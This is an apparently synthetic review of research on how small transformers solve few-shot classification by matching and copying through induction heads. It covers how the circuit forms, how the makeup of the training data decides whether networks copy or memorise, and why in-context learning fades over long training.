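# Synthetic few-shot classification tasks that transformers solve by matching and copying

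## The task, the circuit, and when few-shot classification becomes copying

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind almost all current language models. Once trained, it can often learn a new task from a few examples in its input, without changing its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning and contrast it with in-weights learning, in which the network answers from associations it stored in its weights during training.

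Large language models are hard to analyze, so many researchers study in-context learning in small transformers trained on artificial data. The usual task is few-shot classification. The network receives a short sequence of exemplars (example inputs, such as images of handwritten characters), each followed by a label (an arbitrary class symbol). The last exemplar, the query, has no label, and the network must predict it. The format goes back to work from around 2016 on meta-training, which means training a network on many small learning problems so that it gets better at learning from few examples. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) used this format to study which features of the training data make in-context learning appear.

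In many of these tasks, the correct label appears in the sequence right after an exemplar of the query's class. A transformer can therefore answer every query correctly by finding that exemplar and copying its label. This mechanism needs only two layers, and researchers can trace it step by step. How much it explains about few-shot learning in natural language depends on how often language tasks reduce to matching and copying.

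### Attention, the residual stream and the loss

A transformer turns each token (one item of its input) into a vector, a list of numbers. Each position in the sequence keeps a running sum of the original vector and whatever each layer adds to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel, which layers read from and write to but which does no processing itself. Because the vectors have many dimensions, a layer can write in directions that other layers don't use, so one position can hold information about two different tokens.

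Attention moves information from one position to another. An attention layer contains one or more heads, and each head computes three vectors at every position: a query vector (no relation to the query at the end of the sequence), a key vector and a value vector. The head takes the dot product of the receiving position's query vector q with the key vector k of each position up to and including that one. It turns these scores into weights that sum to one:

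weight on position j = exp(q · k_j) / Σ_m exp(q · k_m)

It then sums the value vectors in these proportions and adds the result to the receiving position's residual stream. A position "attends to" another when it gives that position most of its attention weight.

Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct label. With five possible labels, a network that spreads its probability evenly has a loss of log 5, about 1.61. If it splits its probability evenly between the correct label and one other, the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If it gives the correct label a probability of 1, the loss is zero.

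### The task

In the sequence A 0 B 1 A ?, A and B are exemplars, 0 and 1 are their labels, the second A is the query, and the answer is 0. The sequence follows an example in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024). The paper's standard set-up uses exemplars from Omniglot, a collection of images of handwritten characters from many alphabets. It has K = 50 classes with one image each, L = 5 labels, and N = 2 exemplar-label pairs per sequence. A separate image network, which stays fixed throughout, converts each image into a vector before it reaches the transformer.

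Other versions are larger or more abstract. Chan and colleagues use a 12-layer transformer, N = 8 and up to 1,623 Omniglot classes, and create more classes by rotating and flipping the images. Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, replaces the images with random vectors and trains a two-layer network with N = 8 and L = 32.

Singh and colleagues randomly reassign the labels for every sequence, so the character A may go with 0 in one sequence and with 3 in the next. Across the training data, A goes with all five labels about equally often. Memorizing a label for A therefore doesn't help, and the network has to get the answer from the sequence. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026), a benchmark paper that tests whether matching and copying learned on random vectors carry over to Omniglot, uses the same design for the same reason.

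Singh and colleagues' network does well on 100 character classes that never occur in training and on label pairs held back from training, which it could not do by memorising whole sequences. They ran these tests because a network might conceivably memorise the training sequences. There are 50 × 49 ways to choose two characters in order, 5 × 4 ways to label them and 2 choices of query, which makes 98,000 sequences, or 78,400 after a fifth of the label pairs are held back. In the basic set-ups of Chan and colleagues and of Reddy, however, each class keeps one label throughout training, so a network can also solve the task by memorising the label of each class.

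### The induction circuit on A 0 B 1 A

The solution uses two attention heads, one in each layer. Number the positions 1 to 5.

The first-layer head is a previous-token head. At each label, it attends to the position just before, regardless of what is there, and writes the content of that exemplar into the label's residual stream. Position 2, which holds the label 0, now also holds A, and position 4, which holds the label 1, also holds B. Reddy describes the storage space as a buffer, a set of directions separate from those that hold the label's own content, so that neither overwrites the other.

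| Position | Token | Own content | Content stored from the token before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | nothing |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | A |
| 3 | B | B | 0 (unused) |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | B |
| 5 | A (query) | A | 1 (unused) |

The answer does not depend on the two entries marked "unused", and Singh and colleagues report that their networks do not reliably learn to store them.

The head in the second layer is the induction head. At position 5, its query vector carries the content of A, while its key vectors carry what the first layer stored. The query matches the A stored at position 2, so position 5 attends there. The head's value vector then carries position 2's own content, the label 0, to position 5, and the output layer turns it into a prediction. Matching therefore uses the stored A and copying uses the 0, which are in different parts of the same residual stream. Elhage and colleagues attribute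 this behavior to keys that are shifted one token back, so that a query for A matches the position just after A.

Attention concentrates on the matching position only when the match is sharp. Suppose, as in Reddy's simplified model, that the attention score is a strength β times the overlap between the content at position 5 and the content in each buffer. If different symbols do not overlap and position 1's buffer is empty, position 2 receives e^β / (e^β + 4) of the attention. That is 20% at β = 0, the same as every other position, 65% at β = 2, and 97% at β = 5.

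The weights of a trained transformer match this account. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) trained an ordinary two-layer, attention-only transformer on exemplar-label sequences and examined its weight matrices directly. The first layer's weights make each position attend to the one before. The second layer's weights compare the current token with the token the first layer retrieved, and the output weights produce whatever the second layer retrieves. Apart from some noise, the matrices contain little else. The mechanism grows more complex in models with more layers, but the principle of retrieving a token through an earlier match stays the same, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of language models.

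### Why one layer is not enough

The correct answer is 0 for the sequence A 0 B 1 A and 1 for B 0 A 1 A. In a one-layer network, a label's key vector depends only on the label and its position, so the keys at positions 2 and 4 are the same in both sequences. Muşat and colleagues note that the label and the query at first share no information, so attention has no basis for selecting the correct label. Elhage and colleagues found that one-layer attention-only models in effect use a fixed table of which next tokens become more likely given an earlier token and the current one. Such a table doesn't help when the labels change with every sequence.

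Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved this intuition in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*. Their hard case is a string of exemplar-label pairs followed by a query that matches exactly one exemplar. In the proof, Alice knows all k labels, each either 0 or 1, and Bob knows which exemplar matches. At the query's position, one layer of attention computes a weighted average over the sequence, and this average splits into a part that depends only on the labels and a part that depends only on the exemplars. Alice can therefore send her part to Bob, who adds his own and reads off the answer. Her message needs a number of bits proportional to h × m × p, where h is the number of heads, m the length of the vectors and p the precision of the numbers in bits. But Alice does not know which label Bob needs, so her message must contain at least k bits to let him recover any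 one of them. Therefore hmp has to grow at least in proportion to the length of the sequence.

With two layers, a fixed number of heads and a fixed vector length are enough, as long as the precision grows with the logarithm of the sequence length. The theorem concerns long sequences and rules out little for five tokens, where a big enough one-layer network could do the task. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) later strengthened the two-layer half of the result. It reports that two layers are still enough when the match has to cover several preceding tokens instead of one.

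### When copying is enough

Copying solves a few-shot problem if the sequence contains an exemplar of the query's class, the label next to that exemplar is correct, and the answer is that label itself. The synthetic task guarantees all three conditions. Each can fail independently, and researchers have made use of this.

To remove the first condition, Chan and colleagues build test sequences in which no exemplar shares the query's class. The network then has nothing to match and can answer only from its weights, with about a 1 in 1,600 chance of guessing right. Reddy tests the second condition by giving a familiar class a different label from the one it had in training and counting the new label as correct. A network passes only if it copies the label from the sequence instead of recalling the one it memorised. If the old label counted as correct, the scores would be reversed, because the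 circuit copies whatever label is in the sequence, true or false. Natural language breaks the third condition more often than the others.

What it means for two exemplars to belong to the same class also varies. In the standard task of Singh and colleagues each class has a single image, so the query is an exact duplicate of an earlier exemplar. In the most varied version of Chan and colleagues, each class contains 20 drawings by 20 different people, and the match has to rest on similarity. That sounds like a step towards abstraction, but the step can be very small. Reddy generates an exemplar of class k as

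x = (μ_k + εη) / √(1 + ε²)

where μ_k is the centre of the class, η is random noise of the same size and ε is usually 0.1. With these numbers, the dot product of two exemplars from one class averages about 0.99. For two exemplars from different classes it averages zero and typically strays from it by about 0.13. An attention head that computes dot products can separate 0.99 from 0.13 without any notion of what the members of a class have in common.

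Drawings of the same character by different people are harder to match, but the image network in front of the transformer can do much of that work. The network doesn't have to learn how exemplars relate to labels in either case, because the relation is arbitrary and holds for only one sequence.

### Two meanings of in-context learning

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) linked this circuit to in-context learning in general in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. In transformers of many sizes, induction heads formed early in training, in the same narrow window in which in-context learning improved sharply. One-layer models showed neither change unless the researchers blended each token's key with the previous token's key. They conjectured that "fuzzy" versions of the circuit, which match similar tokens as well as identical ones, account for most in-context learning in large models.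 They noted that their evidence was causal for small models but mainly correlational for large ones.

Language models predict later tokens better than earlier ones, so Olsson and colleagues measured the benefit of context by comparing a model's loss at the 500th token with its loss at the 50th. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) calls this the token-loss difference and defines it as the loss at token 50 minus the loss at token 500, so a higher number means more benefit from context. In the models of Olsson and colleagues, it rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4. A difference of 0.4 means that the model gives the correct token, on geometric average, roughly one and a half times as much probability at token 500 as at token 50.

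The other common measure is accuracy on few-shot tasks. Yin and Steinhardt, for example, show a model ten input-output pairs and one new input, and count how often it produces the right output across 19 language tasks.

On the synthetic task, the choice between few-shot accuracy and token-loss difference hardly matters, because only the prediction at the query counts and copying improves it. In ordinary text the two measures can diverge, because names and phrases recur and a model that repeats them lowers its loss at later tokens without having learned any task. Olsson and colleagues traced this in the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*. When induction heads formed, the model got better at completing "The Dursleys", which occurs several times. It got worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" on both earlier occasions. Yin and Steinhardt found that few-shot accuracy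 and token-loss difference depend largely on different attention heads in trained models, and *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports the same split in three further models.

### A prompt that copying cannot complete

*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) gives the prompt "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", whose answer is Cairo. An induction head that searches for an earlier Egypt finds none. If it matches something similar instead, it finds another country and copies the wrong capital. If it matches the final colon, it also copies Athens or Beijing, the words that follow the earlier colons. Copying would have worked if "Egypt: Cairo" had appeared earlier in the prompt. Here the examples supply only the relation between country and capital, so the capital of Egypt has to come from the model's weights.

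Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, call such tasks abstractive because they require information that is not in the prompt. Antonyms, translation and past tenses are other examples. In an extractive task, the model has to retrieve the answer from the prompt, as when it picks the person's name out of a sentence. The two kinds also use different parts of a network. *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (2023) reports that removing feedforward layers, the parts of a transformer that process each position separately, hurt performance on an abstractive task, while performance on an extractive one held up even with a large share of these layers gone. This fits the induction circuit, which consists only of attention.

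Still, the circuit cannot solve every extractive task on its own. In Şahin and colleagues' example of an extractive task, "foil car purple: foil, pen cloud window:", the answer is "pen", the first word of the second list. The prompt contains the answer, but a head that matches the final colon to the earlier one retrieves "foil". Another mechanism has to work out which word to copy.

The opposite problem affects abstractive tasks with few labels. Todd and colleagues include a task in which the model must mark film reviews as positive or negative. With ten examples in the prompt and both labels equally common, the right label is missing from only about one prompt in a thousand. As Şahin and colleagues point out, a model can then get part of its score by repeating labels from the prompt, even though the task is classed as one that copying cannot solve.

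## Training experiments that vary the data: when networks copy and when they memorise

When every class keeps one label throughout training, a network can either copy the label from a matching pair in the sequence or recall it from its weights. Both strategies give the same answer on every training sequence that contains a match, so researchers cannot tell from a low training loss which one the network uses. They instead test it on sequences where only one strategy works, and then vary the training data to see which strategy the network learns.

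### Bursty sequences and two separate tests

Chan and colleagues mixed two kinds of training sequence. In a bursty sequence, three of the eight exemplars belong to the query's class and three to one other class, so giving the most frequent label doesn't work. The word "bursty" describes how words cluster in text, where a rare name may occur several times on one page and then not again for hundreds of pages. In the second kind of sequence, the exemplars and the query are drawn at random from all classes. With 1,600 classes, the query's class appears among the eight exemplars in about one in 200 of these sequences.

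The test of in-context learning uses two character classes that the network has never seen, with four exemplars each. One class gets the label 0 and the other the label 1, at random for each sequence. Only the outputs for these two labels count, so guessing scores 50%. The test of in-weights learning uses classes from training, in sequences where no exemplar matches the query's class. Both strategies work on the bursty training sequences, so the tests measure which one the network favours.

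After 500,000 training steps, networks trained with a larger share of bursty sequences were better at in-context learning and worse at in-weights learning. Chan and colleagues saw the same effect when they kept the bursty share at 90% and raised the number of classes from 100 to 1,600, and then to 12,800 by rotating and flipping characters. Each class appears less often when there are more classes, but this doesn't fully explain the effect, because the network with 1,600 classes memorised more slowly even after seeing each class the same number of times.

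Giving each class several possible labels also favoured in-context learning. In these runs a class keeps one label within a sequence but may have another in the next. A network that has memorised both labels of a two-label class but does not use the sequence can only guess between them, so its loss cannot fall below log 2. The extreme case is to reassign all labels in every sequence, which leaves copying as the only solution.

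The data that led transformers to learn in context did not do the same for recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry forward a summary of fixed size. Chan and colleagues searched widely over training settings, but none of the recurrent networks scored above chance on the in-context test. They also memorised no better than the transformer, so a stronger tendency to memorise cannot explain the failure.

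### Why these properties matter

Reddy found the same dependence on the data in a much simpler system that uses random vectors instead of images. With K = 1,024 classes and L = 32 labels, about 32 unrelated classes share each label. The network has two attention layers of one head each, followed by a three-layer classifier. Reddy used three layers because shallower classifiers could not memorise all the classes. When no sequence is guaranteed to contain a match, the network does memorise the label of every class, so it has enough capacity to do this even when it copies instead.

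Reddy suggests that the network learns the two solutions independently and at different speeds until the loss reaches zero. Whichever solution it learns first removes most of the loss, leaving little to drive learning of the other. On this account, each property of the data affects the outcome by changing how fast the network learns one solution or the other.

Burstiness helps networks learn to copy sooner. Suppose that a match raises a position's attention score by β and that all other positions score zero. In a sequence of eight pairs and a query, which has 17 positions, a weak match of β = 2 puts 32% of the attention on the correct label if one exemplar matches and 61% if three do. With several matches, even a half-formed circuit therefore lowers the loss noticeably, so training strengthens it sooner.

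A larger number of classes slows down memorising, because there are more associations to store. Copying is the same operation however many classes exist.

Chan and colleagues found, to their surprise, that in-context learning became stronger when the images within a class varied more. They compared classes with a single image, classes with a single image plus random pixel noise, and the full Omniglot classes with 20 drawings each. More variation makes it harder to match the query to an exemplar, but it hinders memorising more. To memorise, the network must learn which of the many possible drawings belong to each of 1,600 characters, whereas to copy it only has to find which of a few exemplars in the context looks most like the query. Reddy obtained the same result by raising the noise level ε.

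Chan and colleagues found that a network learned both to copy and to memorise only when class frequencies were Zipfian. In a Zipfian distribution, the frequency of the class ranked k is proportional to 1/k^α, and α = 1 roughly describes word frequencies in natural languages. With 12,800 classes and α = 1, the ten most common classes account for about 29% of all draws, while the class ranked 5,000 appears about once in 50,000. At this setting, the network showed strong in-context learning and good recall of the ten most common classes. At α = 0, where all classes are equally common, it only copied. When the skew was much stronger, it mostly memorised. At α = 2, the top ten classes already make up about 94% of the data, so the rare ones contribute too little to the loss for the network to learn to copy.

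The two abilities cover different classes. The network sees common classes so often that it learns their labels before it can copy, and the long tail of rare classes then leads it to learn copying. Once copying works, Reddy argues, the loss is near zero on all classes and memorising stops. This fits both sets of experiments, in which networks trained at α = 1 never memorised the rare classes. The two abilities are also less evenly balanced than the two-way test suggests. When all labels count as possible answers, not just 0 and 1, the networks trained at α = 1 do relatively worse, because they less often answer with a label from the sequence.

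### Training sequences without a match

In Reddy's experiments, the network always ended up memorising if some of the training sequences were not bursty, because copying alone could not bring the loss to zero. If a tenth of the sequences are random draws, for example, a network that can only copy has to guess among 32 labels on nearly all of them, at a loss of log 32, or about 3.47. Its average loss therefore cannot fall much below 0.35, whereas a network that knows every label reaches zero.

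This explains why the network learns the labels but not why it stops copying. A network that copied where it could and recalled the label elsewhere would also reach zero loss. Reddy trained networks to do both by adding sequences with new classes and random labels, which cannot be solved from memory. Without these sequences, a network can answer bursty sequences by either copying or recall, so it no longer needs to copy once it has memorised the labels.

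Chan and colleagues nevertheless found strong in-context learning when only 90% of sequences were bursty. Their runs were probably too short to show the end state. Some of their curves already show a shift from in-context towards in-weights learning as training went on, most clearly when fewer sequences were bursty.

### Copying that fades

A network can lose its ability to copy even when every sequence contains a match and copying is enough to solve the task. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained the 12-layer network on bursty sequences only, for up to 50 million steps instead of 500,000. Accuracy on the in-context test rose to a peak and then declined. Meanwhile, in-weights accuracy rose slowly and the training loss kept falling, so the decline was not visible in the loss curve.

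They proposed that copying always leaves the loss slightly above zero, because attention never puts all of its weight on the matching position and some of the output comes from elsewhere. Recalling a stored label does not depend on a match in this way. With enough training, even this small difference in loss could move the network from copying to recall.

Singh and colleagues also found signs that the two solutions compete for room inside the network. In-context learning peaked higher and declined more gently in networks with longer vectors, which give the residual stream more room. In separate tests, longer vectors consistently helped networks trained on data that only memorising could solve, but not those trained on data that only copying could solve. This suggests that the longer vectors did not simply make the network better at copying.

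More classes and a moderate Zipfian skew postponed the decline, while depth made no consistent difference. The decline also appeared when the exemplars were word vectors from the LLaMA language models instead of images. L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights, worked best against it. At moderate strength, the penalty kept in-context learning intact until the end of the runs, and in-weights learning faded instead. Applying the penalty only to the feedforward layers or only to the image network slowed the loss of in-context learning, but in-context learning still faded when the penalty applied only to the attention layers.

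Reddy did not see copying fade. He pointed out that Singh and colleagues used a much larger network and finite training data, and suggested that larger networks might slowly memorise the data. Their data were finite in that the same 32,000 images were used over and over, whereas Reddy's exemplars have fresh noise each time. Whole sequences hardly ever repeated, because the Omniglot set-up allows about 10^27 of them and even the longest run used fewer than two billion.

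Later experiments showed that the fading does not require a large network. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) reproduced it in a network with two attention layers and no feedforward layers in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*. Their sequences had N = 2 pairs, and each of the 12,800 classes had its own label. They also found that the network does not end up memorising in the usual sense.

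### What replaces copying

Singh and colleagues' network rarely scored above chance on the usual in-weights test, even at the end of training. But it scored 98.7% on a test in which the correct label appears in the sequence next to the wrong exemplar. It had learned to use the sequence as a list of candidate labels and its weights to choose among them. The paper calls this context-constrained in-weights learning, shortened here to "hybrid".

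Suppose that in training character X always has the label 24, Y has 25, Z has 26 and W has 27. Four test sequences, each with X as the query, separate the strategies:

| Sequence before the query X | Copying | Recall alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| X 0 Y 1 | 0 | cannot help | cannot help |
| Y 25 Z 26 | cannot help | 24 | cannot help |
| Z 24 W 27 | cannot help | 24 | 24 |
| X 25 Y 24 | 25 | 24 | 24 |

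In the last row, copying and the hybrid give opposite answers. The network answered 25 early in training and 24 late in training. Between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, both strategies were present and the balance gradually shifted.

The change happens almost entirely in the first layer. In the induction circuit, a label's position stores the content of the exemplar before it. In the hybrid, the first-layer heads at a label attend to the label itself. Singh and colleagues believe these heads turn the label into something like a typical exemplar of its class, though they could not verify this directly. The second layer can then, as before, find the position whose stored content resembles the query and copy the label there. In the sequence Z 24 W 27, position 2 now holds a remembered X instead of the Z that precedes it.

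To test this, they combined weights from different points in the same training run. Every version of the network from after the initial plateau behaved as it originally had when given the second layer's final weights. When they instead fixed the first layer's weights at an earlier point, the network's behavior hardly changed from then on. So the induction head survives the disappearance of in-context learning and is then used in another strategy.

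This sharing also helps to explain why copying appears at all if the network later abandons it. Singh and colleagues trained the same network on data with random labels, where only copying works, and it made little progress for a long time. When they gave it the finished second layer from the run on bursty data and kept that layer fixed, it learned to copy quickly. In a stricter version, the second layer came from a network trained only on sequences solvable by the hybrid. This also worked, but only with weights saved after roughly 10 to 32 million training sequences, presumably because earlier weights were too unformed and later ones too specialised. A network that had already fully learned the hybrid also did not learn to copy when trained on bursty data.

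Copying and the hybrid therefore help each other as well as compete, hence the word "coopetition" in the title. As the hybrid slowly grows, it supplies a second layer that copying can use, and copying comes first because it forms faster.

If copying declines because its matches are imperfect, it should last when they are perfect. Singh and colleagues kept 20 drawings per class but made the matching exemplar in each sequence the same drawing as the query. Copying then lasted to the end of training in the two-layer network and showed no sign of declining in a 12-layer network. This is the best evidence for the handicap they proposed in 2023, and it suggests another reason for Reddy's result. At his usual noise level, two exemplars of one class are nearly identical, so copying may have lasted in his network because it was almost as accurate as memorising.

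Variation within a class thus slows memorising, which helps copying to form, but it also makes matches less exact, so copying is the worse solution in the long run. In 2023 experiments by Singh and colleagues, in-context learning peaked higher and then declined more steeply when each class had more drawings. With the total held at 256,000 images, 12,800 classes of 20 drawings sustained in-context learning better than 1,600 classes of 160.

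### Speed, capacity and complexity

Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, tested whether a network copies when there is too much to memorise. They trained a one-layer network on sequences of N = 100 pairs with two labels, and varied K, the number of fixed exemplar-label pairs in the data. The network memorised and never learned to copy when K was well below 10,000, but copied and did not memorise when K was well above it. Close to this threshold, runs that differed only in their random starting weights mostly either memorised or copied, with few in between.

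The threshold does not mark the limit of the network's storage. Its feedforward part, trained alone, could memorise every dataset they tried, up to K = 50,000, but the time this took grew roughly as K^0.7. In their theory, attention learns at a rate proportional to

c / N

where c is the average probability that the memorising part gives to the wrong label. At the start c is one half. It falls as the network memorises, and learning in the attention layer slows down with it. If memorising finishes first, copying never forms.

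Copying takes longer to learn in longer sequences, in proportion to N. For the network to learn copying first, memorising must also take longer, so the theory predicts that the threshold value of K grows as N to the power 1/0.7, or about 1.43. Storage limits alone would not suggest this growth. Nguyen and Reddy measured an exponent of 1.41.

Their theory also describes one way in which copying can fade. Let w be the strength of the copied label in the output, and let m be a number that starts at 1 and shrinks towards zero as the network memorises. After copying has formed, the loss is approximately

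m e^(−w) + λw²/2

where the second term is a penalty on w. The best value of w satisfies w e^w = m/λ. With λ = 0.001, it is about 5.2 when the network has memorised nothing, and about 0.6 when m has fallen to 0.001. Copying slows memorising down by the factor e^(−w) without stopping it, and as the stored labels improve, the penalty wears copying away.

Without the penalty, w keeps growing and copying lasts. The effect of a penalty seems to depend on which part of the network it applies to. Nguyen and Reddy had to regularise attention more heavily than the feedforward layers to make copying fade, while Singh and colleagues preserved copying in 2023 by penalising the feedforward layers or the image network. A penalty cannot be the only cause of fading, however, since copying also faded in the default 2023 runs, which had none. The theory assumes that the match is exact, so it leaves out the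 handicap of inexact matching, which seems to matter in those runs.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, ask why a network would learn these two strategies in this order. They treat training as a choice between two hypotheses, with a built-in preference for the simpler one. After t training steps, the log odds of memorising against generalising (in classification, copying) are

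γ t^(1−a) ΔL − ΔC

Here ΔL is how much lower the loss is with memorising, ΔC is how much more complex memorising is, and γ and a are constants fitted to the data. Wurgaft and colleagues estimate complexity by compressing the code and data that each strategy needs. A list of all the labels takes up more space than a rule for copying, so memorising is more complex. Early in training the complexity term dominates and the network copies. The evidence from the loss grows with t and eventually favours memorising.

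Setting the log odds to zero gives the time at which copying gives way:

t* = (ΔC / γΔL)^(1/(1−a))

Because the exponent is greater than one and more tasks or classes mean a longer list, the time to fading should grow faster than linearly with their number. Wurgaft and colleagues confirmed this in a task where the network predicts draws from one of many urns, although the slowest runs took even longer than predicted. In classification, the full formula, which has only three fitted constants, matched the networks' answers about 92% of the time on average.

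The formula also implies that copying lasts indefinitely if ΔL is zero. This fits the experiment with identical drawings, where copying is no longer the less accurate solution. Wurgaft and colleagues saw copying fade with exemplars that carry fresh noise, so fading does not require a fixed stock of images, and it does not require a large network either. The remaining disagreement with Reddy mostly reflects differences in how long the networks are trained, how exact the matches are and which weights the penalty affects.

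### What accuracy can and cannot show

A good score on unseen classes with random labels is solid evidence that the network takes its answer from the sequence, because its weights hold no label for those classes, but it doesn't show which circuit the network uses. In the one-layer network of Nguyen and Reddy, every token contains an exemplar together with its label, so the network can match and copy in a single step. It passes the test without the previous-token head that a two-layer induction circuit needs. Reddy's case for induction heads rests on both accuracy and measurements of attention during training.

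A low score on the standard in-weights test can also mislead. By this test, the two-layer network of Singh and colleagues appeared to have stored almost nothing, but its final strategy depended on stored associations for 12,800 classes. Nguyen and Reddy's task has only two labels and a hundred pairs in each sequence, so both labels practically always appear, and accuracy cannot distinguish the hybrid from plain recall.

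The choice of labels in the test matters too. In a supplementary experiment in 2023, Singh and colleagues swapped the familiar labels of two classes instead of replacing them with 0 and 1. Networks trained on 1,600 classes never followed the swapped labels more than half the time. They could copy when they had memorised no relevant answer, but when copying and memory conflicted, they tended to use the memorised label. Networks trained on 12,800 classes followed the swapped labels for a while, but the decline appeared earlier on this stricter test.

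In October 2026, *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* compared ordinary 12-layer networks with grown and looped networks on Omniglot. A grown network starts with four layers and duplicates some of them during training until it has twelve. A looped network has four layers and runs through them three times. Every sequence contained a match, and labels were fixed. Over 40 million steps, in-context accuracy rose early and then gradually declined, but the grown and looped networks kept more of it than the ordinary ones and were worse at recalling labels.

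The paper suggests that reusing the same computations might protect copying from being displaced. But an ordinary four-layer network did about as well as the grown one on both tests, so the benefit may come from starting out shallow. The looped network recalled labels far less well, but it also has fewer weights to store them in. When the labels changed in every sequence, all the networks came close to 100% accuracy within a million steps, so their final accuracies barely differed, though the 12-layer network was the last to improve. The paper reports only accuracy for the Omniglot networks, so it is unclear whether the grown and looped ones keep their previous-token heads for longer or just memorise more slowly.

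## Measurements during training: the plateau and the sudden rise

Accuracy tests show which strategy a trained network uses, but not how the mechanism behind it formed. To track its formation, researchers record progress measures during training, which are quantities read from inside the network that indicate how far a mechanism has formed. Reddy recorded four on his random-vector task, with L = 32 and N = 8 as before. In the run he shows in detail, 80% of the training sequences contained new classes with random labels, so the network learned to copy sooner and he could run more experiments.

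### Guessing among the labels present

On sequences with new classes, accuracy rises in two stages. An untrained network guesses among all L = 32 labels and is right 1/L of the time, or about 3%. Accuracy then rises slowly to 1/N, or 12.5%, before jumping to nearly 100%.

During the slow stage, which looks like a plateau, the network learns to guess among the labels present in the sequence. Only eight of the 32 labels occur in any one sequence, so guessing among those eight at random is right four times as often as guessing among all 32. It also lowers the loss from log 32, about 3.47, to log 8, about 2.08. This is a 40% reduction, although accuracy rises by only nine percentage points.

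At first Reddy found this stage puzzling, because the attention patterns just before the jump showed no clear structure. But the network can guess one of the labels in the sequence without matching anything. If the query attends evenly to all the tokens, it receives their average, which contains a trace of each label. The classifier on top of the attention layers only has to recognise these traces and choose one label.

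### Four progress measures

The exemplars are at positions 1, 3, …, 2N − 1, their labels are at positions 2, 4, …, 2N, and the query is at position q = 2N + 1. The correct label is at position r. The attention from position i to position j is a₁(i, j) in the first layer and a₂(i, j) in the second, and π(ℓ) is the probability the network assigns to label ℓ. Reddy averages each measure over 1,000 test sequences.

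| Progress measure | Formula | Even attention | Guessing | Finished circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a label to the exemplar before it | (1/N) Σ_n a₁(2n, 2n − 1) | 17% | 17% | 100% |
| From the query to the correct label | a₂(q, r) | 6% | 12.5% | 100% |
| From the query to all labels | Σ_n a₂(q, 2n) | 47% | 100% | 100% |
| Chance of predicting any label present | Σ π(ℓ) over the labels present | 25% | 100% | 100% |

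The percentages are ideal values for L = 32 and N = 8, not Reddy's measurements. Those in the "guessing" column are for a query that divides all its attention equally among the eight labels.

Reddy trained the network from six random starts. Accuracy jumped at different times, so he aligned the runs at the step where it passed 50%, and the curves then looked nearly the same. During the slow climb before the jump, the network became more likely to predict a label present in the context, and the query's attention to all labels rose. Two other measurements rose only at the jump: attention from a label to its exemplar, which reflects the previous-token head, and attention from the query to the correct label, which reflects the induction head. Both halves of the circuit therefore appeared together.

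The jump doesn't require the query to attend to the labels in general before it attends to the right one. Reddy tested this in a stripped-down network that keeps the usual classifier but replaces the attention layers with three trainable numbers. These set how strongly each token attends to the one before, how strongly the query attends to a match, and how much extra attention the query gives to labels in general. The jump came earlier than in the full network, which shortened the slow stage, but otherwise the four measures behaved much the same. When Reddy fixed the extra attention to labels at zero, the two halves of the circuit still formed just as abruptly.

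### Removing the easier strategy

Learning to guess among the labels present turned out to matter for finding the copying solution. Reddy removed this slow stage by setting L = N = 8, with each label appearing exactly once per sequence. Knowing which labels are present is then no help, because all of them always are, and even an untrained network is right 12.5% of the time. Of six runs with the stripped-down network, two found the copying solution. The other four improved slowly along a different course and settled on a worse solution.

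The full network also learned to copy reliably when L was larger than N but not when the two were equal. Reddy tried several values of L and N, so a small number of labels is less likely to have caused the failure by itself.

Guessing seems to train a part of the network that copying needs later. Attending to the correct label lowers the loss only if the classifier can turn that label's vector into the right output. While the network learns to guess, the mixture of labels reaching the classifier varies between sequences, so the classifier can learn which vector represents which label. When L = N, the mixture is always the same and the classifier learns nothing from it. A slight tendency to attend to the correct label then hardly lowers the loss. Reddy traces the split between good and bad runs to a saddle point, a flat spot in the loss from which training can go either way.

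Two runs succeeded without the guessing stage, so it helps but isn't essential. It may also matter less in language models, many of which use the same vectors to represent input tokens and to predict output tokens (weight tying). Reddy notes that this would align the classifier with the labels from the start and might make the slow stage unnecessary.

An easier strategy can also help a harder one by leading the network to develop a part that both use. In the 2025 experiments by Singh and colleagues, the hybrid strategy produced a second attention layer that copying could use, while in Reddy's task, guessing prepares the output.

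In *Task Diversity Shortens the In-Context Learning Plateau*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2024) found a related effect, in which training on several tasks together shortens the plateau. They trained transformers to infer a function from example inputs and outputs. A network trained only on linear regression took about 35,600 steps to leave the plateau. With five other kinds of function mixed in, it took about 1,900, even though only a sixth of each batch was linear regression. In one of the other tasks, the answer is the product of two coordinates of the input, each 1 or −1, and the network has to infer which two from the examples. A network trained on this task alone was still on the plateau after a million steps, but one trained on the mixture left it after about 2,300.

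During the plateau in these tasks, the network has also learned a partial solution, though a cruder one than Reddy's network learns. Kim and colleagues found that it gives the best answer available without using the examples to identify the particular function. On the product task, this yields 55% accuracy instead of 50%. Reddy's network uses its examples during the plateau, but only as a list of possible answers to guess from.

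### The same rise in a task without labels

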